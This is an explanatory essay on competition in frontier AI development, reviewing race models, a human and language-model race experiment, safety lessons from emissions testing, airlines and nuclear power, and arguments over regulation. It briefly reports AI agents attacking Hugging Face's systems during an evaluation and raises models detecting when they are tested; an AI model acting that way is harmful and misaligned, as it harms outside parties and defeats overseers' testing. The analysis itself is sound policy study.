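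The missile race of the late 1950s is an example of how ignorance about a rival's capabilities can do harm. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test the model.

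A state that knows it is far behind may choose not to use a risky technology. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state uses the technology only if it catches up. People may be less cautious, since players who were behind took more risks in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

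In the races described so far, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser runs dangerous tests during development. Each state then controls less of the total risk and has less reason to be careful, so both cut safety further. AI development resembles this version more closely, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, not after a launch.

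Two rivals might also agree to stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between a race and a moratorium on superintelligence. A country that races and wins avoids catastrophe 85% of the time, while one that keeps to the moratorium and wins always avoids it. Suppose the two are equally capable, and breaking the moratorium would raise a country's chance of winning from 50% to 73%. In the model, a country gains by breaking it only if the loser gets less than about 53% of what the winner gets when there is no catastrophe. If the loser gets more than that, each country does better by keeping the moratorium, even if it cares only about itself.

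### When would companies slow down by themselves?

Developers in these models choose their level of safety once, but real companies can watch each other and change speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed pace slower than full speed.

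A disaster cannot happen while both companies' capabilities stay at or below the level that safety has reached. If either company goes above that level, both face a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of a disaster given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

Suppose the companies start level with each other and with safety. If they race, both develop at full speed forever. If they pace, both advance exactly as fast as safety and never have a disaster. Let *g* be the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of full speed, *a* the rate at which a company's own full-speed progress raises its profit, and *b* the rate at which its rival's full-speed progress lowers it.

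When both race, profits grow at *a* − *b*. When both pace, they grow at *g* × (*a* − *b*), so racing adds (1 − *g*) × (*a* − *b*) to the growth rate. But racing also brings the hazard. If that is constant, it reduces the value of future profits exactly as much as slower growth of the same size would. Pacing is therefore better for the companies when:

hazard rate > (1 − *g*) × (*a* − *b*)

If safety advances at half of full speed and joint progress raises profits by 10% a year, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.10, or 5% a year. The next table also uses illustrative values: *a* is 0.25, *b* is 0.15, and the companies discount future profits by 15% a year.

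| Hazard rate while racing | Chance of disaster within ten years of racing | Value of racing, in years of current profit | Value of pacing | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 33% | 11.1 | 10 | Racing |
| 8% a year | 55% | 7.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 15% a year | 78% | 5 | 10 | Pacing |

At a hazard rate of 4% a year, the companies would rather race even if they could sign a binding agreement to pace. They accept a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years because they can lose only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies counted any of society's losses as their own. The lowest figure consistent with Evan Hubinger's estimate, a 10% chance of disaster within a decade, is a hazard rate of about 1% a year. On these numbers, two companies that cared only about profit would race at that rate too.

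At an 8% annual risk of disaster, both companies would be better off pacing, but racing can persist because neither gains by slowing down alone. Suppose the leader slows to the pace of safety work for two years while its rival keeps racing. The leader loses a year's progress, which lowers its later profits by about 22%. In return it avoids at most two years of the hazard, or about a 15% chance of disaster. It is better off racing, and so is its rival for the same reason.

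The companies can avoid racing if each expects the other to pace too. The leader then slows down to let its rival catch up, and both advance only as fast as safety does. Each keeps to the plan because the other would resume racing if it didn't. So the same two companies, facing the same danger, could race or pace depending on what they expect of each other.

Fudenberg and Koh show that permanent racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard rate exceeds (1 − *g*) × *a*, which is 12.5% a year with the values used here. At a hazard rate of 15%, two years of pacing can avoid a 26% chance of disaster, which is worth more than the 22% of later profits it costs. The leader therefore has a reason to slow down even if its rival never does.

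Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, pacing would become the better choice for the companies at 2% a year instead of 5%. So besides making a given system safer, safety research reduces what companies lose by waiting.

The longer companies put off a pause, the harder it is to justify. Once their models are above the safety level, pausing doesn't remove the danger, because the existing models remain risky until safety catches up. At the 8% hazard rate in the table, two evenly matched companies would pause only if safety would catch up in less than about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they would do better to keep racing.

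A company can also break the arrangement in secret. Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed delay. A company that cheats can race throughout the delay and keep the lead it builds, even if its rival then starts racing too. In the example, pacing could survive a delay of up to about 4.5 years at a hazard rate of 8%, but only about eight months at 5.5%, just above the cutoff. Real delays can last months, as with Claude Mythos. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting new capabilities before deployment.

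These results assume two companies. With more, one holdout could spoil the arrangement, and the others could punish it only by racing too. The model also fixes the speed of safety research, so neither company can increase safety by spending more on that research.

### How much slower would a common rule be?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how long companies that all followed one rule would take to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, which builds up knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous.

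When the companies race, each spends half its computing power on capability research. They get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the shared rule that would maximise their combined value, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 5.8%. A milder rule that could delay them by at most 12 months would still reduce the chance to 47%.

Gan explains the gap by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. Under a common rule, the delay makes the companies' profits worth only 0.25% less, so they accept it if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing company requires a reduction of 8.3 points. If it slows alone, it lowers only its own third of the industry's hazard, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 points. The other 7.5 points reflect its reduced chance of winning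 the commercial prize.

All these figures describe an assumed scenario. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan sets the strength of competition so that racing companies choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows only what would follow if companies raced this fast, not that they do. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain.

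The calibration fails when the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, because no strength of competition then makes companies choose the 50% that Gan assumes. Values below either limit are plausible. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months, and surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10%. However, Gan expects the risk during a full-speed race to be higher than these general estimates.

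But companies facing a short period of 9 or 12 months race even harder if Gan keeps the strength of competition at its original level, and the risk is 77 to 79%. When the risk is very low, impatience and the shared hazard are enough to make companies race at least this fast, even with no prize for coming first.

The common rule also depends on the doubtful assumption that total computing power would double every six months for nearly six years, growing about 2,900-fold, while the companies used just 0.06% of it for capability research. Companies pay for new chips partly with money from customers and investors who expect better models. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the companies' goals and acknowledges that including it could change the results.

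Gan concludes that the White House Accord won't slow the race because it doesn't limit capability research. If its audits led all three companies to raise the share of computing power they use for safety research from 5% to 25%, and they put the rest into capability research, the risk in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same share for safety under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1%. Still, a fall of 21 percentage points would be large for a voluntary agreement. The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work.

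**Full openness.** If every company immediately published all its capability findings, they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. No company could get ahead, so none could win the prize by moving faster. Each company's research would also advance the whole industry and increase the danger for everyone, so each would face the same trade-off as the industry as a whole.

In practice, releases come after a delay and companies keep some research private, so part of the race would remain. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, and it covers catastrophe from loss of control over AI but not from misuse. So it doesn't address the main objection to open-weight models, that criminals can use them too.

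### More competitors, and one that holds back

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when more companies share the same total resources, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. Gan finds a similar pattern when each new company brings its own computing power. The risk is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

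Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are enough companies, they race even if the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. For example, suppose four companies have equal chances of a prize worth 100, and there is a 40% chance of a disaster in which each would lose 50. A company that races can expect to gain 0.6 × 25 = 15 and lose 0.4 × 50 = 20, a net loss of 5. If it drops out, the others continue, and the chance of disaster falls only to 39%. It would then have no chance at the prize and an expected loss of 19.5, so it does better by racing.

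This could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. It also gives companies a selfish reason to want regulation, because a common limit would free them from having to keep up, as Bueno de Mesquita points out in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan models a similar puzzle between states to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment despite acknowledging the danger.

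In these models, the race is safer with fewer companies, but mergers have drawbacks that the models mostly leave out, such as higher prices and more concentrated power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also warn against simply restricting resources. Extra resources make AGI more dangerous when there are many companies, but can make it safer when there are few, because each then has enough to work on safety and speed at once. A limit on chips could therefore improve safety if many companies are competing, but reduce it if only a few are.

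The models differ on how much one careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can credibly commit to slowing down and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's example, one of the three companies cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, and its rivals cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

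Gan finds that if one of three companies slows down slightly, the other two also slow down when the prize for winning is more than three times the rest of a company's value. The first company's slowdown has already improved their odds of winning, so they have less to gain from going faster. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Anthropic's six-week delay was much milder than the restraint in Gan's example, so these results give little reason to expect that the delay slowed anyone else.

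### When could regulation make things worse?

Requiring safety can also hold back useful progress. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) use a model to study when this would happen. Developers work through a series of steps towards a large prize. Those who ignore safety work *s* times as fast, but have a probability *p* of a disaster in which they lose everything. Over time, developers copy whichever behaviour yields the higher payoff.

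If two safe developers compete for a prize they could win soon, they finish together and share it. Two unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast, but share the prize only with probability 1 − *p*. Both do better by being safe if 1 > (1 − *p*) × *s*. If ignoring safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, this condition holds when the risk *p* is above 33%.

But developers don't choose their rivals' behaviour. If a developer meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often, it earns more by being safe only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78% in this example. A safe developer shares the prize with a safe rival and loses to an unsafe one, for an average of a quarter of the prize. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize from a safe rival and shares it with an unsafe one, for an average of three-quarters, earned *s* times as fast but only with probability 1 − *p*.

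| Risk of disaster for an unsafe developer | Better for the developers as a group | What they tend to do | Effect of making them be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Ignoring safety | Ignore safety | Harmful, because it slows them down |
| 33% to 78% | Being safe | Ignore safety | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Being safe | Be safe | Little or none |

Safe developers do much better when the prize is so distant that income along the way matters more. In some cases they are even so cautious that they would benefit from taking more risks, and Han and colleagues think a government should encourage them to do so.

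These thresholds are a poor guide to AI policy because the model counts only the developers' gains and losses, though the idea that regulation can do harm is reasonable. Han and colleagues got similar results when they let disasters hurt other developers too, but that version still leaves out people outside the race. In the model, regulation is therefore harmful even when the chance of disaster is 30%. If the disaster could also hurt millions of people outside the race, a much smaller chance would justify requiring developers to be safe.

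In the original model, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) changes who competes with whom, and shows that when a few developers have far more connections than the rest, unsafe behaviour becomes much less common and there is less need for regulation. A regulator might then be able to influence the whole field by dealing with those few. But the model assumes a large population of developers that copy one another, so it may fit the thousands of teams that build on Qwen better than the handful of companies at the frontier.

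### Which assumptions cause the disagreements?

Armstrong and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous when teams know their rivals' capabilities, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it is more dangerous when capabilities are hidden. The results differ mainly because teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they can use the information only to work out how much safety they must give up to win. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they observe, so they can also use the information to detect cheating. Reporting capabilities to rivals is therefore most useful when the companies have an arrangement to protect. Without one, telling two close competitors exactly how close they are could make both less careful.

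The models also differ on how much one company can reduce the danger by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on the most capable AI, so a leader that slows makes everyone safer until its rival catches up, and a follower that slows changes nothing. In Gan's model, every company adds to the risk. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company that leaves the race can still suffer a disaster caused by the others. The leader's restraint matters most if one model can endanger the world by itself, but a pause by any one company achieves little if several companies already have such models.

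The size of the winner's gain affects the results of all these models. A smaller gain reduces *e* in Armstrong and colleagues' model, makes a moratorium easier to keep, and lowers the danger a racing company will tolerate in Gan's calculations. Some economists doubt that being first in AI is worth as much as the models assume. If they are right, the models overstate the pressure to cut safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every precaution slows development. Han and colleagues assume this too, and add an extra cost for safe developers. In practice, some safety work does slow development, but some also improves the product or helps attract customers and staff. Han and colleagues include a chance that others discover unsafe work, in which case the developer loses its income from that step. The other models largely leave out such penalties, so they understate the pressure that customers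 and courts put on real companies.

Finally, these models generally assume that competitors agree about how dangerous AI is. Suppose one of Fudenberg and Koh's two companies estimates the hazard rate at 2% a year and the other at 10%, with the same profits as in the earlier example. The first would rather race than pace, even if it trusted the second completely, so the second can't get a joint slowdown by promising to keep its word. It would have to show the first convincing evidence of a higher hazard rate.

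## How do people and firms treat safety under competition?

The formal models mostly assume that developers work out which choice benefits them most. Real people may instead copy a rival, take more risks when they fall behind, or stay careful even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Researchers can test this by paying volunteers to play a simple race. They can also study older industries that have accident records from a period when competition increased.

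### A race for two pounds

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and put them in pairs. Each player ran a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing what the other would pick. Their choices earned them steps in the race and points:

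| Player's choice | Steps | Points if the rival chooses Safe | Points if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe was therefore faster and paid more in every round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

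At the end of the race, the winner, or either player after a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds of the 60% version had a 30% chance of losing everything.

In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 61 points when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. At the two higher levels, both would do much better if they both always chose Safe. But if one player always chooses Safe, the other can win the whole prize with a single Unsafe move, at a risk of 10% or less.

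### What did the players respond to?

Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles before the race, to predict how they would play.

The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they would race.

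Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing that people weren't behaving as their model had predicted. Players in that version chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small increase given how much safer Unsafe had become. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group.

The formal models fit these results poorly. In Domingos and Han's evolutionary model of the game, players tend to copy successful strategies. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that its main version predicted Unsafe choices 98% of the time at a maximum risk of 60%, but only 2% of the time at 90%. Real players behaved almost identically at the two levels. Domingos and Han got a much closer fit by assuming that players had only a weak tendency to copy successful strategies and often tried others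 at random.

After their predictions failed, Domingos and Han did an exploratory analysis, looking for other patterns in the data. Researchers who try many comparisons will probably find some patterns that arose by chance, so an exploratory result is best treated as a prediction to test in the next experiment.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onward. In their fullest model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move (log-odds coefficient 0.607). A player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would have had a 65% chance. In the kind of model they had planned in advance, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical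 significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when Domingos and Han left players' first moves out of the model. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed.

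Another possible explanation is that, under the game's rules, only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback. Someone who expected to lose could therefore choose Unsafe and collect the extra points without risk, which would be sensible even for a player who had given up on catching up. A trailing AI company does face a risk, because its models can cause a disaster during testing whether or not it wins.

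The risk in the experiment was also private. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI accident can hurt people who had no part in the race. We can't tell from the experiment whether players would have been more careful if a stranger had also stood to lose money, or less careful if only the stranger had.

Finally, every player had a rival and nobody developed the technology alone, so we can't tell how much of the risk-taking came from competition. If the pattern holds up, the experiment suggests that carelessness can spread from one competitor to another. In that case, seeing a rival be careful might also make people more careful.

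### The same race with language models

Domingos and Han, with Pham and colleagues, then had seven language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano (17%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%) chose Unsafe less often than people did (56% on average), while three Gemini models chose it more often (73% to 83%).

Pham and colleagues warn against concluding from these choices that Claude is cautious and Gemini reckless, because a model can give a valid answer without understanding the game. They tested this most thoroughly on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the game better, but they didn't take the same full test.

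Small changes in presentation also affected the models' choices. When the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the Qwen model's choices varied with the background story if P meant Safe but not if Q did, even though the game was the same. In several other models, describing the company's executive as a risk-taker rather than cautious raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. This shows that the models follow instructions about character, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if a company put them in charge of its safety decisions.

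GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, very close to the human figure. But the rival's last move, which best predicted what people did, was almost useless for predicting what GPT-5.4-nano did. A model can match the human average without responding to rivals as people do, so researchers who want to know how people behave in a race still need to study people.

### When customers want a lenient test

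Firms have much more than £2 at stake, and they have years to learn what is profitable. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied how competition affected private garages that test vehicle emissions for New York State. Their data covered 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other testing sites from 2007 to 2010.

The state fixes the price of an emissions test, so garages can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer can be worth thousands of dollars in repairs. The people who breathe the extra pollution have no say in which garage the driver chooses.

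Bennett and colleagues counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each extra rival raised the garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after they allowed for the cars' age, model and mileage. Because only 7% of cars failed, each extra rival meant that a garage passed about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

Garages may cluster in places where people look after their cars better, so this link alone doesn't prove much. Bennett and colleagues ran several checks that make cheating the most likely explanation:

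- Some sites test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise with the number of rivals nearby.
- A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but the test rules make this much harder for cars from 2001 onwards. Each rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones.
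- Owners of luxury cars are less likely than other drivers to switch garages when there are rivals nearby, and competition didn't make tests of their cars more lenient.

Each nearby rival raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, roughly four times the effect on an established garage. Most new garages closed within two years, so they needed customers quickly, and they couldn't attract them with a low introductory price.

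In 2010 the state's inspectors carried out nearly 7,000 audits to catch cheats, some of them undercover, and revoked or suspended 175 licences, but competition still had an effect. *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022) found a similar problem in Sweden, even though the car inspection market there is heavily regulated and designed to discourage cheating. Across 22.5 million roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015, stations with more competition were more lenient.

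### Airlines after deregulation

In 1978 the United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes. Many people feared that price competition would lead airlines to spend less on maintenance and training. *Fear of Flying* (Rose, 1991) reviewed the evidence and found that the accident rate per flight was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before.

Competition probably didn't cause the fall in accidents, because accident rates had been falling since the 1950s and continued on roughly the same path. But if airlines had made large cuts to safety, accidents caused by equipment failure should have become more common. On the established airlines, these accidents fell by 71%, more than accidents overall.

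The average includes some worrying differences between airlines. Between 1979 and 1986, a passenger on one of the new jet airlines had about a 1 in 870,000 chance of dying on each flight, compared with about 1 in 12 million on an established airline. The figure for new airlines is based on only three fatal accidents, each at a different one of the 19 airlines. When researchers counted all accidents instead of only deaths, the new airlines did no worse than the established ones.

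*Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose's study of 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986, found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially if they were small. A rise in an airline's operating margin from 5% to 10% was associated with about 5% fewer accidents the next year and over 15% fewer fatal ones. Competition could therefore make a struggling airline more dangerous even while the industry overall becomes safer. This suggests watching AI developers that are short of money as well as the leading ones.

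Passengers did little to punish unsafe airlines. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of the travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it for two weeks. Within eight weeks, bookings were almost back to normal. An airline's shares typically lost about 1.5% of their value in the two days after a fatal crash. As Rose points out, this doesn't prove that reputation is unimportant. Passengers already know that planes occasionally crash, so a single accident may not change their opinion of an airline.

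Insurers and regulators reacted more firmly. When pilots were at fault for a crash, higher insurance premiums accounted for a third to a half of the fall in the airline's value. In 1979 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every DC-10 after a crash in Chicago, and the manufacturer's shares fell by a further 10%. The FAA also tightened its rules for small commuter airlines in the late 1970s, requiring better training, maintenance and equipment. These airlines' passenger death rate then fell by more than half, with most of the improvement in the kinds of accident the new rules were meant to prevent.

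The airlines always competed under some constraints. The government deregulated their prices and routes but kept its safety rules and inspectors, and added some new ones.

Deregulation may also have saved lives on the roads, because some people took cheaper flights instead of driving. One study estimated that this saved about 1,700 lives a year. Rose thinks this is much too high, but calculates that even a fifth of the effect would save more than 300 lives a year, more than the number of passengers killed on US airlines in any of the previous ten years.

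### Can competition make an industry safer?

American nuclear power may be an example. Starting in the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that had to compete for customers. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those that weren't sold. After the sales, safety improved and the reactors produced more electricity.

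In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), Hausman explains that managers in a competitive market have good financial reason to avoid safety incidents, because a reactor that has shut down produces no electricity to sell.

The improvement may have been smaller than it first appeared. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems in the data on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller and less statistically significant effect. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The safest conclusion is that competition did no visible harm and may have helped.

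Emergency shutdowns are also far more common than meltdowns. An owner who loses money in every shutdown will try to prevent them, but might not try as hard to prevent a disaster that may never happen. As with airlines, federal safety inspectors stayed in place throughout.

### Which of these industries does AI resemble?

Competition did the most harm in emissions testing, where customers wanted lenient tests and leniency was hard to detect. Four conditions distinguish this case from cases with better outcomes.

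| Condition | Emissions testing | Airlines | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can see failures | Rarely | Yes | Yes, for shutdowns | Sometimes |
| Buyers reward safety | No, drivers want a pass | A little, and briefly | Less important, as a shutdown stops sales | For some faults |
| The firm pays for harm | Hardly ever | Yes, through insurance and lawsuits | Yes, up to a legal limit | Uncertain for large harms |
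| An inspector can stop the firm | Yes, if it catches the cheating | Yes | Yes | Rarely, before release |

AI failures are easy to notice when a system interrupts a service or breaks into someone else's computers, as happened at Hugging Face. Others are much harder to notice. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a friendly chatbot may never learn that it was wrong, and a company can keep a failure in testing secret unless the law requires it to report it. Reporting rules in California and the EU should help, but airlines also had decades of crashes to learn from, and AI developers won't get that chance if the first serious AI failure is a catastrophe.

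AI buyers care about some kinds of safety. A bank won't keep paying for a model that leaks its customers' data, much as a reactor owner wants to avoid shutdowns. But buyers can want less safety, as drivers do at a testing garage. The US defence department demanded that Anthropic remove its restrictions on military use, and a hacker would prefer a model that never refuses. AI companies can also compete on price and ability, so they have less need than New York's garages to compete on leniency.

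Liability is weaker for AI developers than for airlines. After a crash, everyone knows which airline was flying the plane, and its insurer can raise the premium the following year. The victim of an AI agent may not know whom to sue, and the worst AI disasters could cost more than any developer could pay.

The biggest difference from aviation is in inspection. The FAA could ground every DC-10 in the country, but California's and New York's AI laws give regulators no such power over a dangerous model. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor. This is uncomfortably close to how garages ran New York's emissions tests, since an auditor who fails a client may lose that client to a more lenient rival. AI auditors may behave better than the garages did, because they have few clients and a public reputation to protect, but it would be safer if someone other than the company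 chose the auditor.

Another possible remedy is a test that is hard to manipulate. New York's newer cars had such a test, and competition had almost no effect on their results. Without a common test, an AI company and its auditor can largely decide between themselves what counts as a pass. A shared test that neither could adjust would leave much less room for leniency, provided the models couldn't tell when they were being tested.

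## What is the case for leaving competition unconstrained?

Airlines and reactor owners competed without obvious damage to safety, but government inspectors were watching them. Few inspectors have comparable powers over frontier AI companies, and some investors, writers and officials would like to keep it that way. They are often arguing against different things, though, because people use words like "regulation" and "slowdown" for at least four arrangements:

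- **General law only.** This is unconstrained competition, in which the courts deal with any harm afterwards.
- **A common safety floor.** Every company has to pass the same minimum tests, but can then go as fast as it likes. The power to block dangerous models that Amodei requested in June, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes, would enforce a floor.
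- **A common speed limit.** Companies can't advance faster than an agreed rate, even if their models pass every test.
- **A single joint project.** One body builds frontier AI and nobody competes with it. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) comes close to this, with public management of the companies' research on the model of America's national laboratories.

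Many proposals combine safety tests with limits on the speed of development. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is very hostile to Amodei's November plan, lists both compulsory testing for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks and a speed limit on AI that improves itself as parts of the plan. Someone could reasonably accept the tests and reject the speed limit.

### Do customers reward safety?

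Askell and colleagues note that economists who study product safety generally accept that markets encourage it when customers know the risks. Competition strengthens this effect because a monopolist's customers can't switch to another supplier. If an AI agent deletes a client's files, the client can move to a competitor the same week. Europe's top antitrust official also thinks that competition reduces the risk from AI (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

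The argument applies only to people who buy the product and can judge it, so people who don't buy it remain unprotected. Askell and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which sells facial recognition but asked for a law requiring companies to guard against its misuse. Without liability or regulation, a company that pays for such safeguards may never earn the money back.

Defenders of competition can answer that general law already makes companies pay for harm to outsiders. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) prefers liability to compulsory audits because the cost of liability rises with the harm a product does, while an audit costs a harmless start-up about as much as a dangerous large company. This is a good answer for ordinary accidents, but it fails when the damage is more than the company could ever pay for.

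In another version of the argument, which doesn't depend on customers, rivals who fear the same disaster may restrain each other. Fudenberg and Koh trace this idea to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work on conflict. In their own model, though, only a high level of danger rules out a permanent race.

### How much is being first worth?

If being first brings little advantage, companies have little reason to skip a month of testing to release first. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that latecomers often do better than pioneers. A latecomer can learn from the pioneer's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. The small gaps between AI models fit this view. In December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best closed models.

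But a pioneer can also secure scarce chips and researchers, and its customers may find switching inconvenient. Askell and colleagues add that AI development may have no end point, in which case companies keep competing just to stay ahead. If rivals can always catch up within three months, the leader may never feel safe enough to slow down, even though each lead is worth little.

This argument also fits badly with the fear of losing to China. If a lead of a few months matters little, so does a delay of the same length. Someone who uses both arguments has to explain why being first matters so much more for countries than for companies. One possible reason is that a government could use a temporary military advantage before its rival caught up, but that claim needs its own evidence.

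### Do rules protect the companies that ask for them?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compares AI regulation to the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023). In his account, "Baptists" wanted the ban because they sincerely believed alcohol was ruining the country, while "bootleggers" wanted it because they expected to get rich selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen thinks large AI companies are the bootleggers, and that they want "a government-protected cartel" in which nobody can compete without a fleet of lawyers.

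The most convincing argument here is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If a compulsory audit cost $5 million a year, Anthropic would spend as much on computing and infrastructure in a little over an hour, but the start-up Arcee would need a tenth of all the capital it has raised. Critics also distrust the auditors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR, the evaluator Amodei favours, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

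Legislators can reduce the first problem by exempting small companies, as California and New York have done. Someone other than the companies could choose the evaluators. And a rule can be worthwhile even if its supporters profit from it, just as bootleggers' profits did not determine whether banning alcohol was good policy.

Exempting small companies doesn't help everyone, however. According to Townhall, Meta has the most to lose because it publishes open models. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year and could afford any audit. But if the rules required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, no developer could publish weights, however rich it was. A floor could therefore suppress competition from open models without explicitly banning them.

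Townhall's main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and didn't approve a single new major airline in 40 years. This is strong evidence against letting a regulator decide who may compete, but weak evidence against safety rules, because new airlines entered the market once Congress ended the control of fares and routes, even though it kept the safety inspectors.

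Fudenberg and Koh cite two recent critics who warn that intervention could protect incumbents: Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, and the writer Cory Doctorow. In *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), Horowitz defends open models as critical for security, innovation and competition, and opposes the push to restrict them. His firm invests in start-ups that would benefit. Doctorow doesn't want less regulation. On his blog, Pluralistic, he attributes the view that companies will always capture their regulators to right-wing economists, and rejects their conclusion that governments should abolish regulation. He would stop companies from becoming more powerful than the state, and he wants a strong privacy law that individuals could enforce in court when officials won't.

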